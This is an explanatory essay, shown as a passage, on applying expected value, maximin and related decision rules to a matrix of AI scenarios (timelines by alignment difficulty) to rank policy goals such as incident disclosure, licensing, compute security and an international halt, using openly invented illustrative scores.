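# Choosing AI policy goals across scenarios: expected value, maximin, minimax regret and satisficing thresholds

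## Scoring policy goals in a matrix of AI scenarios

Governments, AI companies and foundations have to pick AI policy goals before anyone knows how AI will develop. A ministry with one small team may have to choose among mandatory incident reporting, licences for the most capable AI models, and a way to verify an international halt in AI development. Which would do the most good depends partly on things nobody knows yet, such as how soon AI will be able to do most of the work people do.

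Scenario analysis is one way to choose policy goals without knowing how AI will develop. Analysts describe several futures, judge how well each goal would do in each one, and recommend the goals that hold up across the set, which they often call "robust". Whether a goal counts as robust depends on the rule used to turn its scores into one judgment. Four of the main rules in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, are expected value, maximin, minimax regret and satisficing thresholds.

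### The matrix and its usual axes

A scenario matrix is a grid of possible futures. Its makers pick a few important features of the future that they cannot predict, allow each feature two or three values, and treat every combination of values as one scenario, or cell. Two features with two values each give four cells, and adding a third such feature gives eight.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, builds an example matrix from two existing lists. The economist Anton Korinek considered three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work): AGI in about five years, AGI in about twenty, or business as usual. The AI company Anthropic considered three levels of difficulty for technical safety. Combining the lists gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because a preference about one feature can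 depend on the other. For example, someone might prefer late AGI to early AGI, and easy safety to hard safety, but still want AGI early if safety turns out to be easy.

A grid of scenarios quickly becomes too large to manage. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews, by Kilian and colleagues, has 14 features, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. Analysts therefore have to narrow the set. For its first set of AI scenarios, the UK government's foresight team started with five features and two extremes for each, which made 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and asked experts to vote for the final five. The update, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has six features and again five scenarios.

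Three axes come up most often in this work: timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty.

Timelines are estimates of how long it will take until AI can do most of the work people do. They vary widely, and the wording of the question can shift them by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models of computing power point to the 2030s, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. A matrix column headed "short timelines" therefore means little without a definition of the AI capability in question and a cut-off year.

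Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it in clock time, calling minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades to centuries slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured it by economic growth, and counted a takeoff as slow if output doubles over four years before it ever doubles within one. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can give different results, because AI could improve very fast inside a laboratory before much of it reaches the economy.

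Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Anthropic's version, as Convergence Analysis quotes it, defines the levels of difficulty by how safety research would be useful, rather than by time. If the problem is easy, better techniques help developers train safe systems, and better tests show that the systems are safe. If it is close to impossible, the techniques fail, and the tests are mainly useful for convincing everyone else that they fail.

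A matrix can use other axes. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, crosses the speed of progress with whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. An analyst worried mainly about concentrated power would want that second axis and would learn little from a grid of timelines and alignment difficulty.

An axis should also be something the planner cannot change. This depends on the actor, and Convergence Analysis treats a feature that is fixed for one actor as a possible lever for another. For example, a small country can do little about timelines, but a coalition able to stop large training runs can change them. The Government Office for Science keeps UK government policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. The scenarios in a matrix must likewise exclude the goals under test, so "short timelines" has to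 mean timelines that would be short if nobody pursued those goals. Otherwise, a successful halt would lengthen timelines and move the world out of the column in which the analyst is scoring the halt.

### Deep uncertainty

Some analysts attach a probability to each cell, but the Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its work and describes its scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines this as a condition in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on how to model the links between the driving forces, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the outcomes.

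Anyone who writes a single score in each cell has already chosen one view of how to value outcomes. The remaining deep uncertainty is about the probabilities or the model behind the outcomes, which people do not know or cannot agree on. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) uses the term even more narrowly, as a synonym for "ambiguity", meaning that a decision maker can list the possible states of the world but puts no probability distribution on them.

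AI fits this description fairly well. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Months of argument do not reliably resolve these disagreements. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) exchanged millions of words about existential risks without converging on AI.

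*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two ways policy can fail in this situation. Either the parties cannot agree on assumptions and nothing happens, or they settle on a forecast and the plan fails when the future turns out differently. The paper proposes instead to test each candidate strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails.

That produces a row of results for each strategy, but not a ranking. Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that do "reasonably well" across plausible futures, and they name some sensible ones for governments: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking capability trends, and forums for international coordination. But "reasonably well" leaves open what a strategy is compared with, in how many futures it must do well, and how bad its worst result may be. In *Robustness Metrics*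 (2018), McPhail, Maier and colleagues raised similar questions about environmental planning, where "robust" could mean insensitive to how the future turns out, low in regret, or safe from very bad outcomes. Planners who measure robustness differently can rank the same options differently.

### Four goals, four cells

A small example using timelines and alignment difficulty shows how this happens. Here, "short" means within ten years, and alignment is "easier" if improved versions of present methods are enough. The scores are invented, only to show how the rules work.

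| Goal | Short timelines, easier alignment | Short timelines, harder alignment | Long timelines, easier alignment | Long timelines, harder alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: compulsory reporting of incidents and capabilities | 45 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Halt: capacity to verify an international halt | 25 | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| Licensing: licences and technical standards | 35 | 15 | 95 | 80 |
| Security: protecting model weights and monitoring computing power | 60 | 38 | 65 | 55 |

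The scores in each row follow from some rough reasoning. Disclosure helps in every scenario, though it is never decisive. The capacity to halt is very valuable if nobody can control the next generation of AI, but has little value if alignment is easy. Licensing takes years to set up, so its benefits come late. Security protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft, which helps most when theft is a greater danger than the model itself.

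The table omits takeoff speed, which keeps it small. But the capacity to halt probably matters more if takeoff is fast, so a single score for it under short timelines is an average over fast and slow takeoffs, with weights the scorer hasn't stated.

### What a score has to specify

A score can measure the value of achieving a goal or the expected value of pursuing it, and the two can rank goals in opposite orders. Suppose an ambitious goal is worth 90 and has a one-in-three chance of success, while a modest goal is worth 40 and has a nine-in-ten chance, and either is worth nothing if it fails. The ambitious goal scores higher on the value of success (90 against 40) but lower on expected value (30 against 36). A team deciding how to spend its budget needs the expected value, because the value of success only shows which outcome is more desirable. The chance of success also varies from cell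 to cell, since a law that takes six years to pass is not much use if AGI arrives in four.

The scorer also has to specify whether the scores measure improvement over doing nothing or how well the world turns out overall. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inaction leaves the world at 50 when alignment is easier and at 0 when it is harder. Disclosure's lowest improvement score is 40 and halt's is 20, so a planner who looks only at the worst cell prefers disclosure. Adding the starting points changes disclosure's scores to 95, 40, 100 and 45, and halt's to 75, 80, 70 and 70. The lowest scores are now 40 for disclosure and 70 for halt, so the same planner prefers halt, even though the policies' effects are the same.

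*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) addresses which of these to care about. It argues that benevolence is at bottom a desire that the world be better, and that a desire to make a difference can conflict with it. The conflict gets worse when the person who wants to make a difference is also cautious. The paper argues that such preferences violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of good, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

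For example, suppose that without any action, the world ends up at 0 if a coin lands heads and at 10 if it lands tails. Plan A adds 5 either way, so the world ends up at 5 or 15. Plan B adds 16 on heads and subtracts 5 on tails, so the world ends up at 16 or 5. B is the better gamble for the world, because both plans have the same chance of ending at 5, and B's other outcome is 16 while A's is 15. But a planner who is afraid of making things worse chooses A, because B makes things worse on tails.

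This counts in favour of scoring overall outcomes, at least for cautious planners. But that is much harder, because someone has to put a number on the whole future in each cell. Each score in the table is instead the improvement over doing nothing that a fixed amount of effort would bring, which is easier to estimate. The score already includes the chance of failure. The scores are quantities, not just a ranking, so going from 20 to 40 is worth as much as going from 60 to 80.

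### Dominance, and where agreement ends

One goal dominates another if it scores at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Checking for dominance requires no probabilities.

No goal in the table dominates another. Security has the top score under short timelines with easier alignment, halt has it under short timelines with harder alignment, and licensing has it in both long-timeline cells. A goal with the sole top score in any cell cannot be dominated, so only disclosure could be. Halt and licensing both score below disclosure in the first cell, so neither dominates it. Security scores higher than disclosure in three cells, by 15, 15 and 10 points, but lower in the fourth, 38 against 40. Disclosure therefore avoids being dominated by only 2 points, a smaller difference than anyone could estimate for a real policy.

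In the May 2026 version of their paper, Dominitz and Manski report a near-consensus among researchers that a decision maker should drop dominated options, provided that finding them requires no resources. A planner who switches from a dominated goal to the one that dominates it does at least as well in every cell and better in at least one. Optimists and pessimists can both accept this reasoning, as can people who disagree about probabilities.

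The dominance test is only as good as the list of scenarios, though. Dominitz and Manski warn that a decision maker who considers too few states of the world will wrongly classify some options as dominated. If an analyst deletes the table's column for short timelines with harder alignment, perhaps because it seems far-fetched, security dominates disclosure and licensing dominates halt. This eliminates half of the options without any argument about risk or probability.

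The result also depends on whether the planner can split effort. If a tenth of the effort does a tenth of the good, a plan with nine parts security and one part halt scores 56.5, 42.2, 60.5 and 56.5, which beats disclosure in every cell. Disclosure therefore passes the test only if the planner must back a single goal.

There is consensus on eliminating dominated options, but not on how to choose among those that remain, because no single goal is best in every cell. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that cases with one best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". They think there are reasonable ways to choose among the remaining options, but no uniquely optimal way. They have argued elsewhere for minimax regret, but they do not claim that decision theory makes it more intelligent than other criteria.

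### The four rules

Under expected value, the planner multiplies each score by the probability of its cell, adds up the results for each goal, and chooses the goal with the highest total. Under maximin, the planner chooses the goal whose lowest score is highest. A goal's regret in a cell is the gap between its score and the best score any available goal has there. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the goal whose largest regret is smallest. Under a satisficing threshold, the planner sets a good-enough score and prefers the goals that reach it in more cells.

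McPhail and colleagues break rules like these into three steps: convert the scores if necessary, select which cells to use, and combine the selected values into one number. Expected value averages the unconverted scores across all cells. Maximin also uses unconverted scores, but only the one in the worst cell. Minimax regret converts the scores into regrets and uses the largest. A threshold rule converts each score into a pass or a fail and counts the passes.

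Switching from scoring improvement to scoring overall outcome adds the same amount to every score in a column. This leaves the gaps between goals in that column unchanged, so it doesn't affect rankings by expected value or regret. Rankings by maximin can reverse, as disclosure and halt did above, and so can rankings by threshold.

The planner must supply probabilities for the expected value rule and a cut-off for the threshold rule. Even with these inputs, the four rules do not all rank the same goal first in this table.

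## Expected value with a probability for each cell

To rank the goals by expected value, a planner needs something the table leaves out, which is how likely each cell is. Once every cell has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the formula for four cells is

EV = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

where w₁ to w₄ are the weights and s₁ to s₄ are the goal's scores. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, gives the same formula for any number of states of the world, with "utility" in place of the score.

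A planner with no idea which cell is most likely might start by giving each a probability of 0.25. Licensing's expected value is then 0.25 × 35 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.25 × 80 = 56.25. Security gets 54.5, halt 48.75 and disclosure 45. Licensing scores highest, but only by 1.75 points over security, and the equal weights depend on how the analyst happened to divide the future into cells.

### Testing the weights

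The probability most worth testing is the one for short timelines with harder alignment, where halt has its best score and licensing its worst. Suppose this probability is q and the other three cells split the rest equally. Licensing averages 70 in those three cells, so its expected value is 70(1 − q) + 15q = 70 − 55q. The same calculation gives 60 − 22q for security, 38.3 + 41.7q for halt and 46.7 − 6.7q for disclosure.

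| q | Licensing | Security | Halt | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 64.50 | 57.80 | 42.50 | 46.00 |
| 0.25 | 56.25 | 54.50 | 48.75 | 45.00 |
| 0.32 | 52.40 | 52.96 | 51.67 | 44.53 |
| 0.50 | 42.50 | 49.00 | 59.17 | 43.33 |

Setting pairs of formulas equal gives the values of q at which the best goal changes. Licensing has the highest expected value until q reaches about 0.30, security from there to about 0.34, and halt above that. Security's lead in that range never exceeds one point. No forecaster can tell a probability of 0.30 from one of 0.34, so a planner whose estimate falls around there has three nearly tied goals.

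Away from the crossover points, analysts can disagree a lot about q and still choose the same policy under this rule. One might put q at 0.05 and another at 0.25, and both would choose licensing.

The crossover points also depend on which cell loses weight when q rises. Dominitz and Manski (2026) point out in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that, because probabilities must add up to 1, the probability of one state can't change while all the others stay fixed. Suppose the planner starts from equal weights and raises q by taking weight from a single cell. If that cell is short timelines with easier alignment, halt has the highest expected value when q is above 0.35, and security never does. If it is long timelines with harder alignment, q must exceed 0.46 for halt to have the highest expected value, because halt also does well in the cell that loses weight.

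Disclosure never has the highest expected value, whatever the probabilities. The plan with nine parts security and one part halt does better than disclosure in every cell, so its expected value is always higher. That expected value is a weighted average of security's and halt's, so at least one of those two must also be higher than disclosure's.

### Why separate forecasts are not enough

Analysts usually have one forecast for timelines and another for alignment difficulty. But the formula requires a probability for each combination of timeline and difficulty, and the two forecasts don't determine those probabilities.

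Suppose short timelines have a probability of 0.7 and harder alignment has a probability of 0.5. If the two are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other, the planner can multiply them and give the cell where both occur a probability of 0.35. If harder alignment occurs only when timelines are short, that cell has a probability of 0.5.

| Cell | Independent | Harder alignment only with short timelines |
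|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, easier alignment | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Short timelines, harder alignment | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Long timelines, easier alignment | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Long timelines, harder alignment | 0.15 | 0 |

If timelines and alignment are independent, security has a higher expected value than halt, 52.3 against 50.25, but if they are linked, halt comes out ahead, 51.0 against 50.5. The planner's probabilities for timelines and for alignment, each taken separately, are the same in both cases.

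With these forecasts, halt overtakes security only if the link between short timelines and harder alignment is strong. The probability of having both must be above about 0.47, which means roughly a 67% chance of harder alignment if timelines are short and only a 10% chance if they are long. A weaker link changes the totals, but security still ranks first.

It also isn't clear whether short timelines go with harder or easier alignment. Short timelines leave less time to improve present methods, so those methods are less likely to be enough. But very capable AI that arrives soon will probably resemble today's systems, which present methods were built for. If harder alignment goes mainly with long timelines, security's lead grows. A planner should therefore ask forecasters for separate estimates of how hard alignment will be under short and long timelines, instead of one overall figure.

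Climate economists have met the same problem with tipping points, which are irreversible changes such as the loss of an ice sheet. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a model with five tipping points, in which one tipping event can make others more likely. Together they raised the initial social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from one more unit of emissions, nearly eightfold. A study by William Nordhaus found that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet added little to the overall cost of climate change. According to Cai, that agrees with the five-tipping-point model without the interactions between tipping events.

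### When an unlikely cell decides the result

A cell's effect on the choice between two goals is its probability multiplied by the gap between their scores there. If every goal does equally well in a cell, that cell can't affect the choice, however likely or terrible it is. If the gap is very large, a cell can decide the choice even when its probability is small.

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a fire extinguisher. A house probably won't catch fire, but a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one can justify the extinguisher's cost. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*, Broome (2013) complains that climate scientists concentrate on the most likely outcomes. In their estimates of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, the most likely value tended to be between one and three degrees Celsius, but more than half of the estimates gave a probability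 above 5% to warming of more than 6.7 degrees.

An unlikely disaster doesn't automatically outweigh everything else. Broome compares the tens of millions of deaths that climate change will probably cause with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a catastrophe that kills billions. Billions divided by a hundred is tens of millions, so the two count about equally. The catastrophe dominates only if the planner also counts the people who would never be born. Broome estimates that there would be at least tens of trillions of them if humanity died out within a few thousand years. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether their absence is bad.

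The same arithmetic applies to the table. If short timelines with harder alignment have a probability of 0.01 and the other cells split the rest equally, licensing has an expected value of about 69 and halt about 39. Halt's score in the unlikely cell would have to rise from 80 to more than 3,150 for the two policies to tie.

On a scale from 0 to 100, a cell with a 1% probability can move a comparison by at most one point. An analyst who gives 100 to preventing human extinction in one cell and 95 to a well-run licensing system in another has therefore ruled out in advance, perhaps without meaning to, that an unlikely catastrophe could decide the comparison. But if scores have no upper limit, any cell with a probability above zero could decide it. Broome thinks there must be a limit, since humans are a finite species on a finite planet.

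### The case for the rule

The main defence of expected value is that people who depart from it have inconsistent preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among options satisfy certain conditions, or axioms, ranks those options by expected utility, for some set of probabilities and some utility function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

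One axiom requires that the person can compare any two options and that their preferences never run in a circle. The usual argument against circles is that someone who preferred halt to security, security to licensing and licensing to halt would pay a little for each swap and end up with the original goal and less money.

Much of the rest comes from the sure-thing principle. If a person would choose A on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, they should choose A without knowing which. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) quotes Savage's example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He finds he would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy.

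The sure-thing principle can support an option that fails the dominance test. Security fails that test against disclosure because it scores 2 points lower if timelines are short and alignment is harder. But a planner who learned that timelines were short might still choose security, because it scores 15 points higher in the other short-timeline cell. A planner who learned that timelines were long would choose security, which scores higher in both long-timeline cells. If the planner would choose security in either case, then by the sure-thing principle they should choose it now.

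Savage made part of this idea an axiom: the ranking of two options must not depend on cells where they have the same result. Suppose two goals both score 10 in one cell, while in the other the first scores 40 and the second 20. Raising the shared 10 to 30 shouldn't change their ranking. Under maximin it does, because the goals tie at 10 before the change and the first wins by 30 to 20 after it.

Baccelli and Hartmann prove that this axiom is equivalent to a kind of dominance if the person's preferences are complete and contain no cycles, which makes it seem hard to reject. But they also report a widespread view that it is the most contentious of the axioms specific to uncertainty.

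The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic reason for doubt in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second choice differs from the first only in that yellow wins either way, so by Savage's axiom the preference shouldn't switch. People who switch are choosing the bets whose odds they know. The case for using expected value under deep uncertainty is strong if switching is a mistake, but much weaker if it is a reasonable response to missing probabilities.

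The rule needs specific probabilities, and Savage's proof doesn't supply them, even to someone who accepts every axiom. Two planners who set q at 0.1 and 0.5 can both be coherent, but they will choose different goals.

It also does not show that the planner should average the scores themselves. The theory allows for caution by letting utility rise more slowly than the score. If utility is the square root of the score, for example, equal weights favour security (7.35) over licensing (7.12), because licensing's score of 15 now counts more heavily against it. Broome thinks that people should maximise expected goodness itself, without this adjustment, but that view needs a further argument.

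Broome knows of no sound way to justify the theory except by defending its axioms one by one. He grants that there are genuine reasons to doubt it, but thinks it is nearer the truth than the alternatives. In *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* (2012), he adds that the axioms apply even where there are no objective probabilities, such as the known odds of a dice roll. His advice for climate policy is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad, *Tough enough?*, 2020).

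### When the best guess is wrong

Mogensen and Thorstad use Broome's advice to introduce an objection that they think motivates much of the work on deep uncertainty. The objection is that a policy that is best under the planner's guessed probabilities can be poor, or even catastrophic in expectation, under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.

This could happen with licensing. At q = 0.25, its expected value is 1.75 points higher than security's. But suppose the evidence is also compatible with q = 0.6, where licensing has an expected value of 37, against 46.8 for security and 63.3 for halt. Many people would choose security over licensing, giving up 1.75 points at their best guess of q = 0.25 to avoid losing nearly 10 if q is 0.6.

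A defender of expected value can answer that a planner who takes q = 0.6 seriously shouldn't be calculating with 0.25. If the planner thinks the two figures are equally credible, they should use the average, 0.425, and at that value halt has the highest expected value by a comfortable margin. Savage made the general point that a person who has probabilities for which probabilities are right can combine them into a single set. On this view, the planner's best guess already includes their doubts about it.

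But the planner now needs weights for the guesses. If the evidence is too thin to support a probability for each cell, it is hard to see how it could support precise probabilities for the guesses. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that even an ideally rational person would sometimes have only imprecise opinions because the evidence is imprecise, so they won't accept that the average is what the planner really believes.

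However, the objection can't rule out every goal that falls short on some reasonable guess, because licensing, security and halt all do, and no goal would be left. Critics need a stronger claim, perhaps that licensing fails on *more* of the reasonable guesses than security does. But counting guesses looks a lot like giving them probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the guesses are not rival candidates for one correct answer, so a measure of how many there are isn't a probability. They aren't sure how many people this reply will persuade.

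Expected value can serve as a standard of rational choice or as a method for making decisions, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. Thoma notes that someone could accept the standard and still think the method is bad, if people estimate the inputs badly and do better with simpler rules. A planner could then agree with what Savage proved and still refuse to choose a goal based on four guessed probabilities.

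### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has a different complaint, about honesty. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020), he criticises researchers who report exact predictions that their evidence can't support. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws will affect the federal budget. In March 2010, the office and a congressional tax committee jointly predicted that the Obamacare legislation would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. They gave no range, and the press largely reported the figure as fact. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that for similar estimates of tax changes, an honest figure could often be half or twice the published one.

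Manski doesn't think that assigning a probability to each cell always avoids this, even though it allows for several possible futures. In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski make the same criticism of researchers who put a probability distribution over their assumptions with little credible basis for choosing one. For example, one institute could publish q = 0.1 and recommend licensing, while another publishes q = 0.5 and recommends a halt, and both could sound equally sure.

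Sometimes the probabilities are plainly placeholders. Dominitz and Manski describe a study by the economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent, who represented the US central bank as averaging over three models of the economy. The calculation needed a probability for each model in late 1959, when nobody had yet developed two of them. Cogley and Sargent acknowledged the problem and gave those two models a probability of 0.01 each.

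One of Manski's objections to false certainty is that people who plan as if one future were certain have no reason to pay for research, because they think there is nothing to find out. This objection doesn't apply to expected value planners, who can gain from learning which cell is true. With equal weights, someone who could learn the true cell before choosing would pick the best goal in each and average 78.75, 22.5 points more than licensing alone.

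Manski also notes that planning for one future rules out spreading resources as a precaution. Expected value allows spreading, but only where extra effort on a goal brings less and less benefit. If scores rise in proportion to effort, a mixed plan is worth the average of the single-goal plans it combines, so it can't beat the best of them.

The objection that the probabilities themselves lack support is harder to answer. An analyst can partly answer it by publishing the crossover points, where the best option changes, along with the option that has the highest expected value. Manski similarly suggests that the budget office give a low and a high estimate instead of one figure. "Licensing, if q is below 0.30" is a weaker claim than "licensing" and easier to defend. A reader who puts q at 0.1 and one who puts it at 0.2 can both act on it, but a reader who thinks q could be anywhere from 0.1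 to 0.6 still can't tell whether to choose licensing.

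## Maximin: judging a goal by its worst cell

A planner who can't narrow q down can do without it by using maximin, under which only the lowest score in each row matters. Dominitz and Manski write the rule as

max over c of (min over s of w(c, s))

where c is an option, s is a possible state of the world, and w(c, s) is the score of that option in that state. The planner works from the inside out, finding the minimum for each goal and then picking the largest of those minimums.

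The rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. According to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he defined it in a 1939 paper that treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem. Wald worked with losses, so his version minimises the largest expected loss and is called "minimax". In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) thought minimax seemed, in general, a reasonable solution when the probabilities of the states don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them.

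| Goal | Lowest score | Cell where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 40 | Short timelines, harder alignment |
| Security | 38 | Short timelines, harder alignment |
| Halt | 20 | Long timelines, easier alignment |
| Licensing | 15 | Short timelines, harder alignment |

Disclosure beats security by 2 points under maximin, but a planner who chooses it gives up 10 to 15 points in each of the other three cells.

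Halt comes third because maximin ranks each goal by its lowest score, and halt scores lowest when alignment is easier and timelines are long. Its score of 80 when timelines are short and alignment is harder doesn't affect its rank. The cell that is worst for the world would be the worst cell for every goal only if the planner scored overall outcomes rather than improvements.

### A cell where every goal nearly fails

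Suppose a colleague points out that the table leaves out the possibility that alignment is impossible, in which case every goal on the list would do little more than delay the result. The planner adds a fifth cell for this case, with invented scores of 1 for disclosure, 3 for halt, 2 for licensing and 1 for security.

These are now the lowest scores in every row, so halt wins by one point. Licensing moves from last place to second, and disclosure ties with security for last. The other four cells in each row no longer affect the ranking. Even if licensing scored 100 in all four of those cells and halt scored 4 in each, halt would still win.

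Under maximin, the choice depends entirely on the difference between 3 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, which nobody could estimate. That difference wouldn't matter much under expected value, because a cell with a probability of 0.1 and a largest gap of 2 points can move a comparison by at most 0.2 points.

The planner could break ties by comparing the next-worst cells, and so on. If every goal scored exactly 1 in the new cell, the planner would return to the original table and choose disclosure. But scores of 3 and 2 are not tied. The planner could treat any difference under 5 points as a tie, and then security wins with or without the fifth cell, because disclosure's 2-point lead also stops counting. The 5-point threshold would still need to be justified.

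The planner could also leave the cell out. Dominitz and Manski warn against listing too many states as well as too few, and use "nihilist" for someone who disregards credible information about what is possible. But it is hard to say that credible information rules out the possibility that alignment is impossible. So the choice between disclosure and halt depends on whether the planner lists a scenario in which neither does much good.

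### Dividing the effort

Disclosure has another problem if the planner can split effort between goals and the scores scale with effort. A plan with nine parts security and one part halt then beats disclosure in every original cell, so no expected value planner would choose disclosure, whatever their probabilities. It is the only goal of which this is true, yet a planner who applies maximin to single goals will choose it.

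Wald (1947) proved a general result behind this in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*. Under weak conditions, if an option isn't best for any set of probabilities, another option that is best for some set does at least as well in every state.

Maximin also applies to mixed plans. Let p be the share of effort that goes to security, with the rest going to halt. The plan scores 25 + 35p under short timelines with easier alignment and 80 − 42p under short timelines with harder alignment. Raising p increases the first score and lowers the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at p = 5/7, where both are 50. The plan then scores about 52 and 59 in the long-timeline cells, so its worst score is 50, 10 points higher than disclosure's.

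No other plan guarantees more than 50. We can show this by giving short timelines with easier alignment a weight of 6/11, short timelines with harder alignment 5/11, and the other cells zero. Security then has an expected value of (6 × 60 + 5 × 38)/11 = 50, and halt has (6 × 25 + 5 × 80)/11 = 50. Disclosure has about 43 and licensing about 26. No goal averages more than 50 under these weights, so no mixture of goals does either. A plan that scored more than 50 in every cell would average more than 50, so no such plan exists.

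These are the least favourable weights, meaning the ones that make the best available expected value as low as possible. The two numbers are both 50 because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Suppose the planner picks the shares of effort and an opponent picks the weights to keep the planner's average down. The theorem implies that, for any finite table, the highest average the planner can guarantee equals the lowest ceiling the opponent can impose. Wald extended the idea to statistics, where, under weak restrictions, a minimax solution is also the best choice for someone who holds the least favourable probabilities. The theorem requires mixed plans. With single goals only, the best guarantee is 40 and the lowest ceiling is still 50.

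Both long-timeline cells have a weight of zero, so the cautious planner acts as if certain that timelines are short. The planner doesn't have to believe this, and no opponent decides how hard alignment will be. But the plan gives up a lot in the long-timeline cells, where licensing scores 95 and 80, and this matters to readers who think long timelines are likely.

Splitting effort may not produce proportional benefits, as the arithmetic assumes. A team with two-sevenths of the staff it needs to verify a halt might verify almost nothing. If it achieved a tenth of the full benefit, the mixed plan would score about 35 under short timelines with harder alignment, and disclosure would again have the better guarantee.

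Mixing doesn't help with the fifth cell. Moving any effort away from halt lowers the plan's score there below 3, so the best mixed plan is halt alone. The least favourable weighting puts all the weight on impossible alignment.

### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought that ignoring probability made the rule absurd, because someone who followed it could never cross a street. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is dying in a crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

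Harsanyi's underlying objection is that an event should matter less as it becomes less likely, and at some point should stop controlling the decision. In the original table, security has a higher expected value than disclosure whenever q, the probability of short timelines with harder alignment, is below about 0.83, no matter how the remaining probability is divided among the other cells. A maximin planner still chooses disclosure even if q is one in a million.

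Defenders of maximin can reply that Harsanyi chose an example where people know the odds. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers the similar objection that only infinitely risk-averse people would use maximin. He thinks this objection assumes the planner knows the probabilities, when people recommend maximin only for cases where the planner doesn't.

This works for the plane but only partly for the table. A planner can be very unsure about q and still be fairly confident that it isn't above 0.83, which is enough to prefer security to disclosure.

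The objection can also be made without probabilities, as John Rawls, the philosopher who made maximin famous outside statistics, describes in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). Suppose one option yields 0 or n, depending on the state of the world, and another yields 1/n or 1. Maximin favours the second option for every n. When n is 1,000, that means giving up a possible 1,000 to guarantee a thousandth. Rawls accepts that at some point this becomes irrational.

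He answers that such cases don't come up when people choose the basic principles of a society, because the other principles they adopt rule them out. Nothing similar rules them out in a matrix of AI scenarios, and the cell where alignment is impossible creates almost exactly such a case.

### When ignoring the odds makes sense

Rawls calls maximin "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty", but he gives three conditions, borrowed from the economist William Fellner, that make it plausible. They are that the chooser has no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, that the chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and that the rejected options could lead to outcomes the chooser can hardly accept.

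Harsanyi grants that maximin gives sensible answers in some cases like these, but says this happens only where expected utility would give the same answer or one nearly as good. He and Rawls were debating justice, and *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) argues that they disagreed because they held different moral ideals, not because of a technical mistake about decision theory. Rawls's case for the rule therefore doesn't automatically apply to a planner whose cells are possible futures rather than places in society.

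In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious threats before they have proof. In one of his examples, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no information about the odds, B looks like the obvious choice. Gardiner concludes that governments should avoid the worst case when Rawls's conditions hold and the threat is realistic. He thinks climate change and genetically modified crops both qualify, though Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a badly dated example.

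*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

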